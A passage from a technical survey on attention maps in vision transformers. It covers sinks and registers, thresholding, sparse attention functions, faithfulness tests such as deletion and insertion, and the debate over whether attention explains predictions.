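RFEM's gains over rollout are all much smaller than the spreads, so the filter will not help on every image. The average gains can still be reliable, because the uncertainty of an average shrinks as the number of images grows. If the spreads are standard deviations over images, the difference in gaze AUC on MexCulture has a standard error of about 0.015, and the gain of 0.071 is more than four times that. The gain in deletion AUC, 0.022, is only about one and a half times its standard error if that test used the same 284 images. Comparing the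 methods image by image would be more precise, since both were applied to the same photographs.

On SALICON, the deletion scores are nearly identical, and the small gain in gaze AUC could be chance. RFEM did clearly better on the overlap between the map and the gaze record when both are scaled to sum to 1 (0.704 compared with 0.647). That measure depends on how a map spreads its values, which is what a filter changes most. The improvement therefore looks more convincing for plausibility than for faithfulness.

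Gradients helped more than the filter on MexCulture. SAW, which uses gradients without the filter, improved on rollout by 0.086 in gaze AUC and 0.049 in deletion AUC. Adding the filter to SAW improved these by a further 0.019 and 0.014. On SALICON, however, gradients alone did not improve gaze AUC.

A third test used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and the same kind of perturbation score as the AG-CAM tests, on which higher is better. RFEM scored 8.05 and RFEM-Class 8.33. AttnLRP, which passes the class score backwards through the whole network, scored 8.69, and none of the other methods exceeded 7.90. RFEM is also fast, taking 0.012 seconds per image compared with 0.011 for rollout.

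Ayyar and colleagues varied K from −0.5 to 2 on MexCulture, and most measures were best between 0.5 and 1. In the worked example, K = −0.5 would give a negative threshold and keep all 196 patches, while 0.5 and 1 would keep only the outlier. Their rollouts are probably less peaked than the row in that example, which may be why a moderate K works.

Their training settings omit the K used for the main results. If they chose K from this experiment, the MexCulture scores are somewhat inflated, because they chose K and tested the method on the same dataset. The experiment also does not show how much of the gain comes from the filter, how much from keeping the heads separate, and how much from weighting them by their maximum.

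### How a threshold can produce a clean outline

A mask can show sharp contrast even when the weights barely differ. Suppose the weights in a row are spread evenly between 0.0050 and 0.0052. A threshold of the mean plus one standard deviation would keep about 41 of the 196 patches at full brightness and turn the rest black, although the largest weight is only 4% above the smallest. RFEM's weighting by the maximum would at least give such a head little influence.

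If those slight differences favour the centre of the image, the 41 patches form a compact region that will often cover the object, because photographers tend to centre their subject. As a baseline, Ayyar and colleagues included a map with a single bright spot in the centre, which uses no information from the model. On ImageNet it scored 1.26, compared with 0.02 for a random map.

Enlarging the map adds detail that the original lacks. Bilinear interpolation, the default in the OpenXAI Project's code, fills the space between patch centres with gradual transitions. Thresholding at half the range then turns an isolated bright patch into a diamond with curved sides. Around a group of patches, it produces a smooth contour that can seem to follow an object's edge more closely than a grid of 16-pixel squares allows. Applying the threshold first, then enlarging each patch as a uniform block, shows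 the real resolution.

The threshold can also be fitted to the object. *Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Visual Grounding for Remote Sensing Images and Videos* (2026) made masks from a vision-language model's attention and tested thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5. As the threshold increased, scores for locating and outlining objects rose and then fell, because low thresholds let in background and high ones lost the objects' edges. If someone adjusts the threshold for each image until the mask fits, the outline comes partly from their own knowledge of the object.

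Attention studies could copy the approach in *AutoThreshold* (2026), which compares a fixed threshold of 0.5, a single threshold chosen on separate validation images, and Otsu's method applied to each image. It reports a threshold chosen using the correct mask only as an upper limit, since nobody has that mask in practice.

*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) applies the same four rules to every model (two fixed brightness cuts, a clustering method and Otsu's method) so that its results don't depend on a single rule. Otsu's method was the most robust on that paper's masks, which were drawn by image generators, but it picks only the outlier in the worked example, so a rule that works well on one kind of map needs to be tested again on another.

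### What to report with a mask

A reader needs to know the thresholding rule and its setting, the order of all the steps before thresholding, and whether anyone looked at annotations to choose the setting. The unthresholded map should appear next to the mask, along with masks at a lower and a higher setting. Applying the same rule to a network with random weights gives a baseline for overlap scores.

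The caption should also give the number of marked patches and their share of the original weight. In the worked example, the 60% rule marks 18 object patches after the outlier is removed, so the picture appears to show most of the attention on the object, but those patches hold 22% of the class token's original attention weight.

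## Changing the model so that it gives clearer maps

In the worked example, most thresholds separated the object from the background only after the outlier was deleted. Changing the model can keep such outliers off the image grid from the start. The changes that take the least compute edit a few activations in a finished model. Adding tokens, changing the attention function or changing the training objective usually requires new training. A map from the changed model describes that model, so it can explain a prediction by the original model only if the two behave almost identically.

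### Moving the sink in a finished model

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to move high-norm tokens out of the image while the model runs. These tokens are abnormally long patch vectors that often act as sinks. To find their source, the researchers first examined OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The vectors appeared after the MLP step of layer 6, and the class token began to attend strongly to single patches right afterwards.

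An MLP contains intermediate units called neurons, each with one activation per token. Fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 were consistently very active at the longest patch vector, and the ones shown in the paper were active at the other high-norm patches too. Jiang and colleagues call neurons of this type register neurons and find them in three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark the patches whose vectors are longer than a cutoff, 75 in OpenCLIP and 150 in DINOv2-L.
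2. Average each neuron's activation over the marked patches, in all layers up to about the point where the long vectors appear.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2-L.

They then add one token of zeros to the input. For each register neuron, they copy its highest activation among all tokens to the added token and set its activation to zero in every other token. The long vector now forms in the added token, which they call a test-time register. The class token's attention moves there too, so the bright spots disappear from the map.

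The same edit can put high-norm tokens on any chosen patches, even in the shape of a heart. Giving random neurons the same high activations did not have this effect. This is strong evidence that register neurons determine where high-norm tokens form, at least in the two models that Jiang and colleagues studied closely.

Setting the register neurons' activations to zero for all tokens lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. With a test-time register, accuracy stayed at 71.3%, the same as in the original model. The model needs a sink, but a register can serve as one instead of a patch.

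When a patch becomes a high-norm token, the model loses most of what the patch contained, as an experiment with misleading text shows. CLIP can misclassify an object if someone has written the name of another object on the picture. In a collection of about 1,000 such images, the text caused misclassification 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto the text, this fell to 7.5%, about as low as when they painted over the text (7.6%). This experiment goes further than the earlier probes because it shows an effect on predictions.

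For DINOv2-L, they could compare the edited model with a public version trained with four registers.

| Measure | No registers | Test-time register | Trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class, % correct | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| Labelling regions of scenes (ADE20k), overlap | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Estimating depth (NYUd), error | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.382 |
| Finding objects with LOST (VOC 2007), % correct | 32.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
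| Attention map against object outline, overlap | 38.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 |
| Attention map against object outline, % of pixels correct | 87.6 | 87.6 | 91.4 |

The edit gives almost all of the benefit of trained registers for finding objects, without any training. But the last two rows show that judging maps by eye is unreliable. Removing the bright spots from DINOv2-L's maps hardly improved their overlap with objects, and the model with trained registers had the lowest overlap of the three, although its maps look clean. In OpenCLIP, a test-time register raised the overlap from 34.7 to 40.0 but lowered the share of correct pixels from 76.0% to 74.2%.

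One test-time register was enough. Splitting the activations among five registers barely changed their contribution to the other tokens (cosine similarity 0.985).

The edit also works in a model that answers questions about images. Jiang and colleagues found 100 register neurons in the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B and added one register. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and the bright spots disappeared from the map of the answer's attention to the image. In one example, the cleaner map showed that the model had located the "man closest to us" in the wrong place.

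### Training with registers

Darcet and colleagues introduced vision transformers trained with registers, a few learned vectors added to the input after the patch embedding, in the same way as the class token. The registers start out the same for every image and can take in information in every layer. The model discards them after the last layer.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compared versions of DINOv2-L trained with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. A single register removed the visible artefacts. It also brought most of the benefit for labelling regions and estimating depth, where there seemed to be a best number of registers, while ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more. The paper settled on four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

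With four registers, no patch in DINOv2 had an abnormally long vector, but some of the registers did. Information about the image also moved to the registers. Without registers, a linear probe identified the type of aircraft from a patch with an abnormally long vector 73.3% of the time. In a model with one register, it did so from the register 71.1% of the time, and from an ordinary patch only 14.5% of the time.

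In the worked example, suppose a register takes over the outlier's score of 7 and the outlier patch drops to 0, like the rest of the background. The register then has about 65% of the weight, and each object patch still has 0.012. But the register has no square in the map, so min-max scaling puts the object at 1 and the background at 0. The map was almost empty and now separates the object perfectly from the background, although the class token gives the object no more attention than before. A caption should therefore give the share of the weight that went to the registers.

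Adding registers has the same effect on the map as deleting the outlier by hand, but it also lets the former outlier patch keep its own content inside the model. Ordinary patches gain little. A probe that predicted a patch's position was right for 66.3% of ordinary patches without registers and 65.8% with them. High-norm tokens made up only about 2% of the patches, which helps explain why most results changed little.

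| Model (without / with registers) | ImageNet, % correct | ADE20k overlap | NYUd depth error | LOST on VOC 2007, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 / 84.7 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 0.511 / 0.512 | 11.7 / 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 / 78.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 38.8 / 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 / 84.8 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 0.378 / 0.366 | 35.3 / 55.4 |

LOST is the exception, perhaps because it starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, so a few unusual tokens can make it start from the wrong patch. Registers did not improve LOST's results with OpenCLIP, where Darcet and colleagues ran it on the value vectors, which are free of the artefacts even without registers. DINOv2 with registers still did worse than the original DINO, which scored 61.9.

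Registers can only remove artefacts that a model would otherwise have. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in DINO or the two smaller DINOv2 models, so an almost empty map from one of these models probably has another cause. Measuring how well maps overlap with objects cannot show whether maps from models with registers are also more faithful.

### Adding registers to a trained model

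Training a large model from scratch is expensive. A less expensive option is to add registers to a trained model and continue training. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) tried this with their entry to the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a model that controls a simulated household robot. The model's image encoder, SigLIP, divides each of three camera images into 256 patches. To understand the robot's failures, the team mapped the attention from the tokens for the robot's next movements to these patches.

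The maps were nearly useless because the same few squares lit up in all three cameras and in every frame. The average maps of different episodes had a correlation of 0.97, and twelve squares received 31.9% of all attention to the images. The team traced this to a few extremely long position embeddings in SigLIP, one of which had a length of 313, compared with an average of 22. These sinks stay in fixed squares, unlike those in DINOv2, which usually appear on plain background and so change position from image to image.

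Larchenko and colleagues added eight registers per camera to the image encoder, and similar extra tokens to the two transformers that process its output. They also gave every attention layer of those two transformers a learnable sink, which is an additional entry in the softmax with no token behind it. With a learned score $b$ and a learned value $u$, the output for query $i$ becomes

$$o_i = \frac{e^{b}\,u + \sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

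If $u$ is zero, the head can use the sink to do nothing, as with a null sink. Otherwise, the sink adds the same vector for every image, much like a broadcast sink. The robot model learns $u$, so it can do either.

The new registers did not replace the old sinks on their own. Early in the main training run, the bright squares were unchanged and the registers had hardly moved from their initial values. This was probably because the old sinks already worked, so replacing them would have barely reduced the loss. A new token that receives little attention also gets only a small gradient through its score.

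The team then moved the sinks by hand while training was under way:

1. They initialised the registers with the position embeddings of the brightest squares.
2. They replaced the position embedding of each of those squares with the average of its neighbours.
3. They reset the optimiser's running averages for the parameters they had changed.

The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps. Afterwards, the maps followed the objects and the robot's grippers. Test-time registers also depend on this kind of explicit transfer, so adding an empty token is probably not enough for most models that are already trained.

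The evidence for the improvement is limited. The published before-and-after pictures show different tasks and use different colour scales. Larchenko and colleagues did not test the changes separately, and they say they have no evidence that the robot succeeded more often. But they found the maps and a list of how much attention each group of tokens received useful for debugging.

### Attention functions that reach zero

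Registers give softmax a better place to put excess attention. Another approach replaces softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$p_j = \max(0,\ z_j - \tau)$$

Here $z_j$ are the scores of one query, and the function chooses $\tau$ so that the weights sum to 1. Entmax is the general form, with an adjustable order $\alpha$. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* gives it as

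$$p_j = \bigl[(\alpha-1)\,z_j - \tau\bigr]_+^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

The plus sign means that negative numbers become zero. At $\alpha = 2$ this is sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes softmax. Entmax-1.5 lies between the two.

For three scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, sparsemax starts with the highest score. If only that score counted, $\tau$ would be 1. The second score is above 1, so it counts too, and $\tau$ becomes (2 + 1.5 − 1)/2 = 1.25. The third score is below 1.25, so it gets a weight of zero. The other two get 0.75 and 0.25.

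| Scores | Softmax | Entmax-1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 4, 1.5, 0 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

As the second row shows, these functions give all the weight to the highest-scoring token once its score leads the second highest by $1/(\alpha-1)$, which is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for entmax-1.5. The outlier in the worked example leads by 4, so putting either function into the finished model would give the object no weight. The weights must also still sum to 1, so a head with nothing to add still needs a sink.

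A model trained with entmax from the start can learn different scores from one trained with softmax. A softmax head has to keep widening the gaps between scores to push weights closer to zero, whereas entmax-1.5 always gives a patch a weight of exactly zero if its score is at least 2 below the highest. But a patch with zero weight gets no gradient through its score, so training can't easily make its weight positive again.

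Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, used entmax-1.5 in every layer of a small DINO model, ViT-S/16, trained for 200 epochs on ImageNet. Su wanted to fix a problem with long training, in which a model's patch vectors can become less useful for labelling regions even as the model gets better at classifying whole images.

Su's explanation is "semantic diffusion". The training objective rewards information about the whole image, and attention lets the model spread this information to all patches, including ones whose content does not justify it. If this is right, high-norm tokens are a symptom rather than the cause.

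Su found that the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the object's bounding box more often in shallow layers than in deep ones. But the shallow patch vectors were worse for labelling regions, so good patch vectors need information about the wider scene as well as their own location. Adding the class token's vector to each patch vector improved the labelling and largely removed the decline in the last layers. Su therefore wanted to make attention more selective without confining it to nearby patches.

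| DINO ViT-S/16 | ImageNet, % correct | VOC overlap | ADE20K overlap | Cityscapes overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 69.50 | 42.80 | 19.85 | 36.79 |
| Softmax with four registers | 70.03 | 44.34 | 19.52 | 36.00 |
| Separate processing of class token and patches | 70.04 | 46.22 | 20.51 | 36.45 |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.06 | 48.78 | 21.97 | 37.87 |

Entmax improved region labelling on all three datasets, by 6 points on VOC and 1 to 2 points on the others. Registers helped only on VOC, which is not surprising because this type of model has no high-norm tokens. Entmax barely changed the depth estimates.

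The VOC result is large enough to take seriously, but Su tested only one small model and did not repeat the training with other random seeds. The comparison also doesn't measure whether entmax reduced the spread of global information, so the improvement is consistent with semantic diffusion but does not establish it. The clearer pictures in the paper show the patch vectors in colour, not attention maps.

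### Can more sparsity make a map easier to read?

The original complaint was that a few patches held too much attention. Whether a sparser function helps depends on what makes the map hard to read. If an outlier hides the object, setting background weights to zero doesn't help. In the worked example, doing this to all 175 background weights would only move the object from 0.017 to 0.018 of the colour range.

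Zeros do help if the map is hazy because the background holds a lot of weight. The second head in the comparison of mean, maximum and minimum has no outlier. Softmax gives the object 70% of the weight in that head, while sparsemax or entmax-1.5 would give it all of the weight.

That result depends on all object patches having the same score. If half of them scored 2.5 instead of 3, softmax would put the weaker half at 59% of the colour range. Entmax-1.5 would put it at 4% and sparsemax at zero, so a small difference in score would make half of the object disappear.

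Zhou, Fritz and Keuper (2024), in *MultiMax*, describe a trade-off between sparsity and keeping several peaks. They prove that changing the temperature of softmax can improve one only by worsening the other. DeiT-small's accuracy stayed between 79.9% and 80.0% at temperatures from 0.5 to 2, but fell to 5.1% at 0.1.

Their alternative, MultiMax, changes the scores before softmax and treats low and high scores differently. In its simplest form it is

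$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} t_b\,x + (1-t_b)\,b & x < b \\ x & b \le x \le d \\ t_d\,x + (1-t_d)\,d & x > d \end{cases}$$

When $t_b$ is above 1, scores below $b$ fall further below the rest, and when $t_d$ is between 0 and 1, scores above $d$ move closer together. The model learns $b$, $d$, $t_b$ and $t_d$.

In the worked example, invented settings of $b = 2$, $t_b = 2$, $d = 3$ and $t_d = 0.25$ would change the background, object and outlier scores from 0, 3 and 7 to −2, 3 and 4. The object's share of the weight would rise from 24% to 84%, and its patches would rise from 0.017 to 0.37 on the colour range. The outlier would still be the brightest patch, because the function keeps the order of the scores.

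When Zhou and colleagues trained a vision transformer with MultiMax, all layers except the first two learned this general shape. ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.6%. This suggests that classification benefits from less weight on the background and smaller gaps between the strongest patches, which would also make maps easier to read.

### Inhibited Self-Attention

van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, also weaken the background, but by subtraction. For each row they compute the usual softmax weights $A^+$ and a second set, $A^-$, from the same scores with the opposite sign. This second function, softmin, gives the largest weights to the lowest scores. The new weights are

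$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \max\left(A^+_{ij} - \alpha A^-_{ij},\ 10^{-10}\right)$$

and the method then rescales each row to sum to 1. The inhibition strength $\alpha$ starts at 1 and changes during training.

Applying this to the worked example with $\alpha = 1$ would reduce the background's weight to almost zero. The outlier's weight would rise from 0.655 to 0.737, and the object's from 0.240 to 0.263, so the map would look as empty as before. In the second head, which has no outlier, the object would get almost all the weight.

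Van der Wal and colleagues claim that no patch-by-patch transformation of an ordinary attention map could give the same result. Within one row, this is not correct. A softmin weight is inversely proportional to the softmax weight of the same patch, so before the cut at zero the new weight is

$$A^+_{ij} - \frac{\alpha c_i}{A^+_{ij}}$$

where $c_i$ is the same for all patches in the row. A patch with a higher softmax weight always keeps a higher value, except where both fall to the minimum. The function alone therefore can't move an object ahead of an outlier. Any such change has to come from what the model learns when it trains with this function.

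There is evidence that the model trained with inhibition learns something different. In its last layer, attention scores covered a narrower range and had fewer extreme peaks than in the standard model, where a few tokens received most of the weight.

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the maps by measuring how much of each map's total value fell on the object, using about 12,500 ImageNet images with exact object outlines. They repeated this after removing all values below a cutoff, set as a percentage of the map's maximum. At high cutoffs, the share on the object was more than 25 percentage points higher than in the standard ViT-S/16 and about 5 points higher than with differential attention, which subtracts one softmax from another and needs a second set of queries and keys.

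This is a large difference in plausibility, but Van der Wal and colleagues made the maps with CheferCAM, which uses gradients, so the maps do not show plain attention weights. They also trained separate versions with a class token for the maps, while the ViT-S/16 models they used to measure accuracy had no class token.

| Test | ViT-S/16: standard / inhibited | DeiT-S: standard / inhibited |
|---|---|---|
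| ImageNet, % correct | 78.9 / 79.0 | 79.9 / 80.1 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions), % correct | 39.4 / 40.4 | 42.2 / 42.9 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, % correct | 81.6 / 83.8 | 81.5 / 83.5 |

Waterbirds tests whether a model relies on the background. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land, so a model that uses the background does badly on waterbirds on land. Both models gained about 2 points, which suggests that they rely somewhat less on the background. In another test, a watermark of Chinese characters raised accuracy on pictures of cartons by 28.7 points in the standard DeiT-S and by 23.0 in the inhibited one, so the inhibited model seems to rely less on this shortcut. The other three improvements with watermarks were within the variation between runs.

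The results for object detection are similar. When van der Wal and colleagues placed the objects of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, in front of unrelated landscapes, the standard detector's score fell from 38.2 to 37.5. The inhibited detector scored 38.6 with both the original and the unrelated backgrounds. These changes in behaviour are much smaller than the change in the maps, so a model can produce maps that look far more focused while making nearly the same predictions.

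### Training heads to attend to different regions

A map can also be hard to read because all heads attend to roughly the same broad area. Nozawa and colleagues saw this in DINOv2 with registers, whose heads mostly favoured the centre of the image. To fix this, they kept softmax and added two training objectives, both based on a random box in each image.

In the first, the inside-focus loss, the teacher network receives only the part of the image inside the box. The student receives the whole image, but its last attention layer uses only the heads with the most attention inside the box. The other heads' outputs are set to zero, and the remaining ones are scaled up to compensate. As in DINO, the student learns to match the teacher's output.

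The outside-focus loss does the reverse. The teacher gets the image with the box masked out, and the student uses the heads that attend most to the area outside the box. The boxes are random, so neither loss needs labels or outlines. In the main experiment, each loss replaced 5% of DINOv2's whole-image loss.

Nozawa and colleagues trained large models from scratch on ImageNet. They tested the maps by averaging all heads, keeping the patches above the mean and comparing the result with the outlines of objects.

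| Training | Attention map overlap, ImageNet | Attention map overlap, VOC | LOST on VOC 2007, % correct | ImageNet class with a linear probe, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | 63.67 | 58.10 | 58.6 | 82.6 |
| Inside-focus loss added | 63.93 | 57.82 | 56.0 | 81.4 |
| Outside-focus loss added | 63.65 | 58.23 | 42.0 | 81.7 |
| Both added | 67.29 | 60.68 | 61.6 | 81.8 |

The two losses improved the maps only when used together. The inside-focus loss alone improved accuracy near the edges of images but reduced it in the centre. The outside-focus loss alone produced a single bright patch in the top left corner, even though the model had registers, which are supposed to prevent similar artefacts. Registers therefore do not guarantee a clean map under every training objective, although the patch was absent when both losses were used.

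In a picture of doughnuts in front of a box, every head of the original model attended at least partly to the box. After training with both losses, several heads each attended to one doughnut, and another attended to the box but not the doughnuts. Having separate heads for separate objects can make it easier to see what information a model has about each one.

Overlap improved by 1.0 point in the base-size model and 4.2 points in the giant one. However, the original base model already scored 68.32, higher than the large model with both losses. The new losses also lowered the large model's ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points with a linear probe and 1.4 points with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that attention to many regions is less suited to pictures with one dominant object near the centre, which are common in ImageNet.

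## Testing whether the map explains the prediction

A map that follows an object closely is plausible, but it explains a prediction only if it is also faithful to the model. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, point out that a heat map can cover a tumour because of the structure of the image, even if the model did not use that region. A faithful map can also look implausible, since it has to highlight a watermark if the model uses one to recognise cartons.

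Training can raise plausibility directly. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to the training loss that lowers a map's values outside the object's outline and raises them inside. Their maps come from Grad-CAM, although they call them "attention". On photographs of pets, the maps of a ViT-B/16 then overlapped with the animals by 80.2%, compared with 3.2% when the penalty used rough regions from CLIP. Because the penalty rewards overlap, a high overlap does not show how the model reaches its predictions. Hundal and colleagues had to measure faithfulness separately, and they report that it also improved.

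### Deletion and insertion

The usual tests of faithfulness change the image and record what happens to the prediction. The deletion test has five steps:

1. Run the model on the whole image and note the predicted class and its probability.
2. Rank the patches by their values in the map.
3. Replace the highest-ranked patch with a filler, such as black or a blurred copy, and note the new probability of the same class.
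4. Continue down the ranking until no original patch remains.
5. Plot the probability against the share of patches removed and calculate the area under the curve.

A low area is good, because the probability should fall quickly if the map ranks the important patches first. The insertion test starts with an image of only filler and restores the patches in the same order, so a high area is good. The perturbation scores of AG-CAM and BiCAM compare deletion in this order with deletion in the reverse order.

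In the worked example, suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and this falls by 0.045 for each object patch that is hidden. Hiding background patches, including the outlier, has no effect. The map ranks the outlier first, then the object patches, then the rest.

| Patches hidden | Which patches | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.90 |
| 1 | The outlier | 0.90 |
| 11 | The outlier and half of the object | 0.45 |
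| 21 | The outlier and the whole object | 0 |
| 196 | All | 0 |

The probability stays at 0.9 for one step and then averages 0.45 over the next 20, so the deletion area is (0.9 + 20 × 0.45)/196, or about 0.051. A map that ranks the object first would score 0.046. The insertion area is 0.849 for this map and 0.854 for the one that ranks the object first. Random orders would average 0.45 on both measures.

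The map that looks almost empty gets a nearly perfect score because the outlier, though it holds two thirds of the attention weight, is only one misplaced patch out of 196 in the ranking.

Deletion also tests a patch's pixels rather than the token at that position. If the outlier is a sink, hiding its pixels may make another background patch the sink. The prediction would then hardly change, even though the model still depends on having a sink.

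### Only the order counts

Deletion and insertion use a map only to rank the patches. If a function $f$ always increases, then

$$f(a_i) > f(a_j) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad a_i > a_j$$

The linear, logarithmic, sigmoid and temperature-2 colour scales all keep the same ranking, so the deletion test produces the same altered images, probabilities and area. In the worked example, the deletion area is 0.051 for all four, however different the maps look. The deletion score therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these scales to another.

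Rescaling can change the score if another step follows it:

- **Adding maps.** When the head with the outlier is added to the one without, a sigmoid moves the object ahead of the outlier. The deletion area improves only from 0.051 to 0.046, but the overlap with the object, after min-max scaling and a cut at 0.5, rises from 0 to 0.95.
- **Cutting a map.** The 60% rule keeps only the outlier and leaves the other 195 patches tied. If the test breaks the ties at random, the average deletion area rises to 0.452, about the same as for a random map.
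- **Enlarging a map.** Bilinear interpolation surrounds the outlier with pixels of middling value. With linear scaling, many of these rank above the object, while with a sigmoid the object ranks above most of them. A test that removes pixels can then give the two maps different scores.

The first case may explain why adjusting BiCAM's temperature changed its overlap scores so much more than its perturbation scores. Softening before the sum can change the order, but it changes the area above a threshold far more.

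### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known case against reading attention weights as explanations comes from research on text. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. Their argument rests on two premises:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients or the change in output when a word is left out. The correlations were often weak.
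2. If the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. They often found some.

They concluded that attention weights often fail to show why a model made its prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly disputed the second premise. They argued that a model computes its weights from the input and that training fits the rest of the model to those weights, so inserting other weights for a single text does not show that a trained model would ever produce them. They therefore trained entire models to make similar predictions with different attention. They then used the original and alternative attention weights as fixed weights in a simpler network that processed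 each word separately. The original weights helped this network more, so they contained information about the words.

They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. Two different sets of weights can each describe a way to reach the same answer. Whether attention then counts as an explanation depends on what "explanation" means. One of several possible accounts may be enough for someone who wants a plausible account, but someone who wants to know what this model did needs the account to be unique.

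Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed two baselines: the normal variation in attention between training runs with different random seeds, and a model that weights all words equally. On some text datasets, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so there is little reason to ask whether attention explains the prediction on those datasets.

The argument from alternative weights applies to images. In one head of ViT-B/16, the class token's row has 197 weights and the head's output has 64 numbers. A change to the weights must meet 64 linear conditions to preserve the output and one more to preserve the sum of the weights. This leaves at least 197 − 65 = 132 independent directions of change. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions gives another valid row with the same output.

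Other attention rows with the same output therefore always exist. How different they can be depends on the value vectors. If two patches of sky have identical values, all the weight on one can move to the other without changing the output. Every head has such alternatives, whether or not its weights are informative, so their existence doesn't show that the weights are uninformative. This supports the reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Stronger evidence requires carrying a change through the whole model and then measuring the prediction.

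The first premise also applies to images, with the same weakness. The test needs a faithful reference measure, and a gradient describes only the effect of a small change. In the FocusViT experiments, the correlation between rollout and the effect of changing the image was below 0.05 on all five datasets. This agrees with what Jain and Wallace found for text, although none of the other maps correlated well either.

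Unlike these recurrent models, a vision transformer has attention in every layer, so a single row covers only one step of the calculation. Its tokens also mix information from the whole image, and some of them are sinks or registers. The case against treating one row as an explanation of the prediction is therefore stronger for images than it was for text.

### Clean maps in large DINOv2 models

Maps from the last layer rest on the assumption that the class token collects its information from the patches there. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption and tested it in DINOv2. Registers remove the bright background spots from the maps of large DINOv2 models, but they also give the class token another source of information:

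$$o_{\text{class}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

The map shows only the class token's attention to patches, not its attention to registers. Lappe and Giese measured how attention was split between the two in four models with registers, using photographs from COCO. In the small and base models, the class token attended mostly to patches. In the large and giant models, it attended more to registers. The split varied widely between images in the giant model, and for some images almost none of the attention went to patches.

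Attention shares alone do not show how much the registers contribute to the output, because the registers might have short value vectors or repeat what the patches already provide. Lappe and Giese therefore set the weights of either the patches or the registers to zero in the last attention layer and compared the result with the normal output. For this comparison they left out the residual connection, which they studied separately.

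They measured the agreement with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{tr}(XX^T YY^T)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(XX^T XX^T)\;\text{tr}(YY^T YY^T)}}$$

Each row of $X$ and $Y$ describes one image in one version of the model, with the average over images subtracted. CKA is 1 if the pattern of similarities between images is the same in both versions and close to 0 if the two patterns have nothing in common.

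In the small and base models, the output from patches alone agreed almost perfectly with the normal output. In the two larger models the two outputs no longer agreed closely, and in the giant model the output from registers alone was closer to the normal output than the output from patches alone. Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the normal output, using one image for each of the 1000 ImageNet classes, and tested it on the output from patches alone. The classifier did poorly for the two larger models.

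For one photograph, the giant model's map looked clean, but the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the layer's total output. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, so the map described a part of the calculation that was almost unrelated to that output. Lappe and Giese note that the effect is weaker in other images.

These results also help with the open question of whether sinks carry information about the individual image. Fesser and colleagues found that broadcast sinks contribute nearly the same vector to the patches for every image. The vectors of the giant model's longest register have an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few extreme dimensions dominate that number, and layer normalisation shrinks them before the attention step. CKA removes anything that is the same for every image, so the registers must carry information about the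 individual image to have matched the output as they did. The class token apparently receives this information even if the patches do not.

The residual connection can bypass the patches too. In DINOv2 without registers, Lappe and Giese split the class token's new state into a contribution from the patches and one from its own earlier state, which includes both the residual connection and the class token's attention to itself. They compared the lengths of these contributions as a rough measure of influence. Both contributed in the three smaller models, but the earlier state dominated in the giant model.

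The class token's development across layers fits this. In the three smaller models, its state changed sharply in the last layer. In the giant model, it changed gradually and was already very similar to its final state by the second-to-last layer. CKA confirmed that here too, the patches alone did not reproduce the larger models' output.

These results all concern the last layer. The information in the registers and in the class token's earlier state also came from the image, but through earlier layers that the map does not show. Lappe and Giese suggest that large models have more capacity than they need and finish most of the work early, but they did not test this directly. They found no such problem in the widely used base model. Its maps pass this test, but that does not prove they rank the patches correctly.

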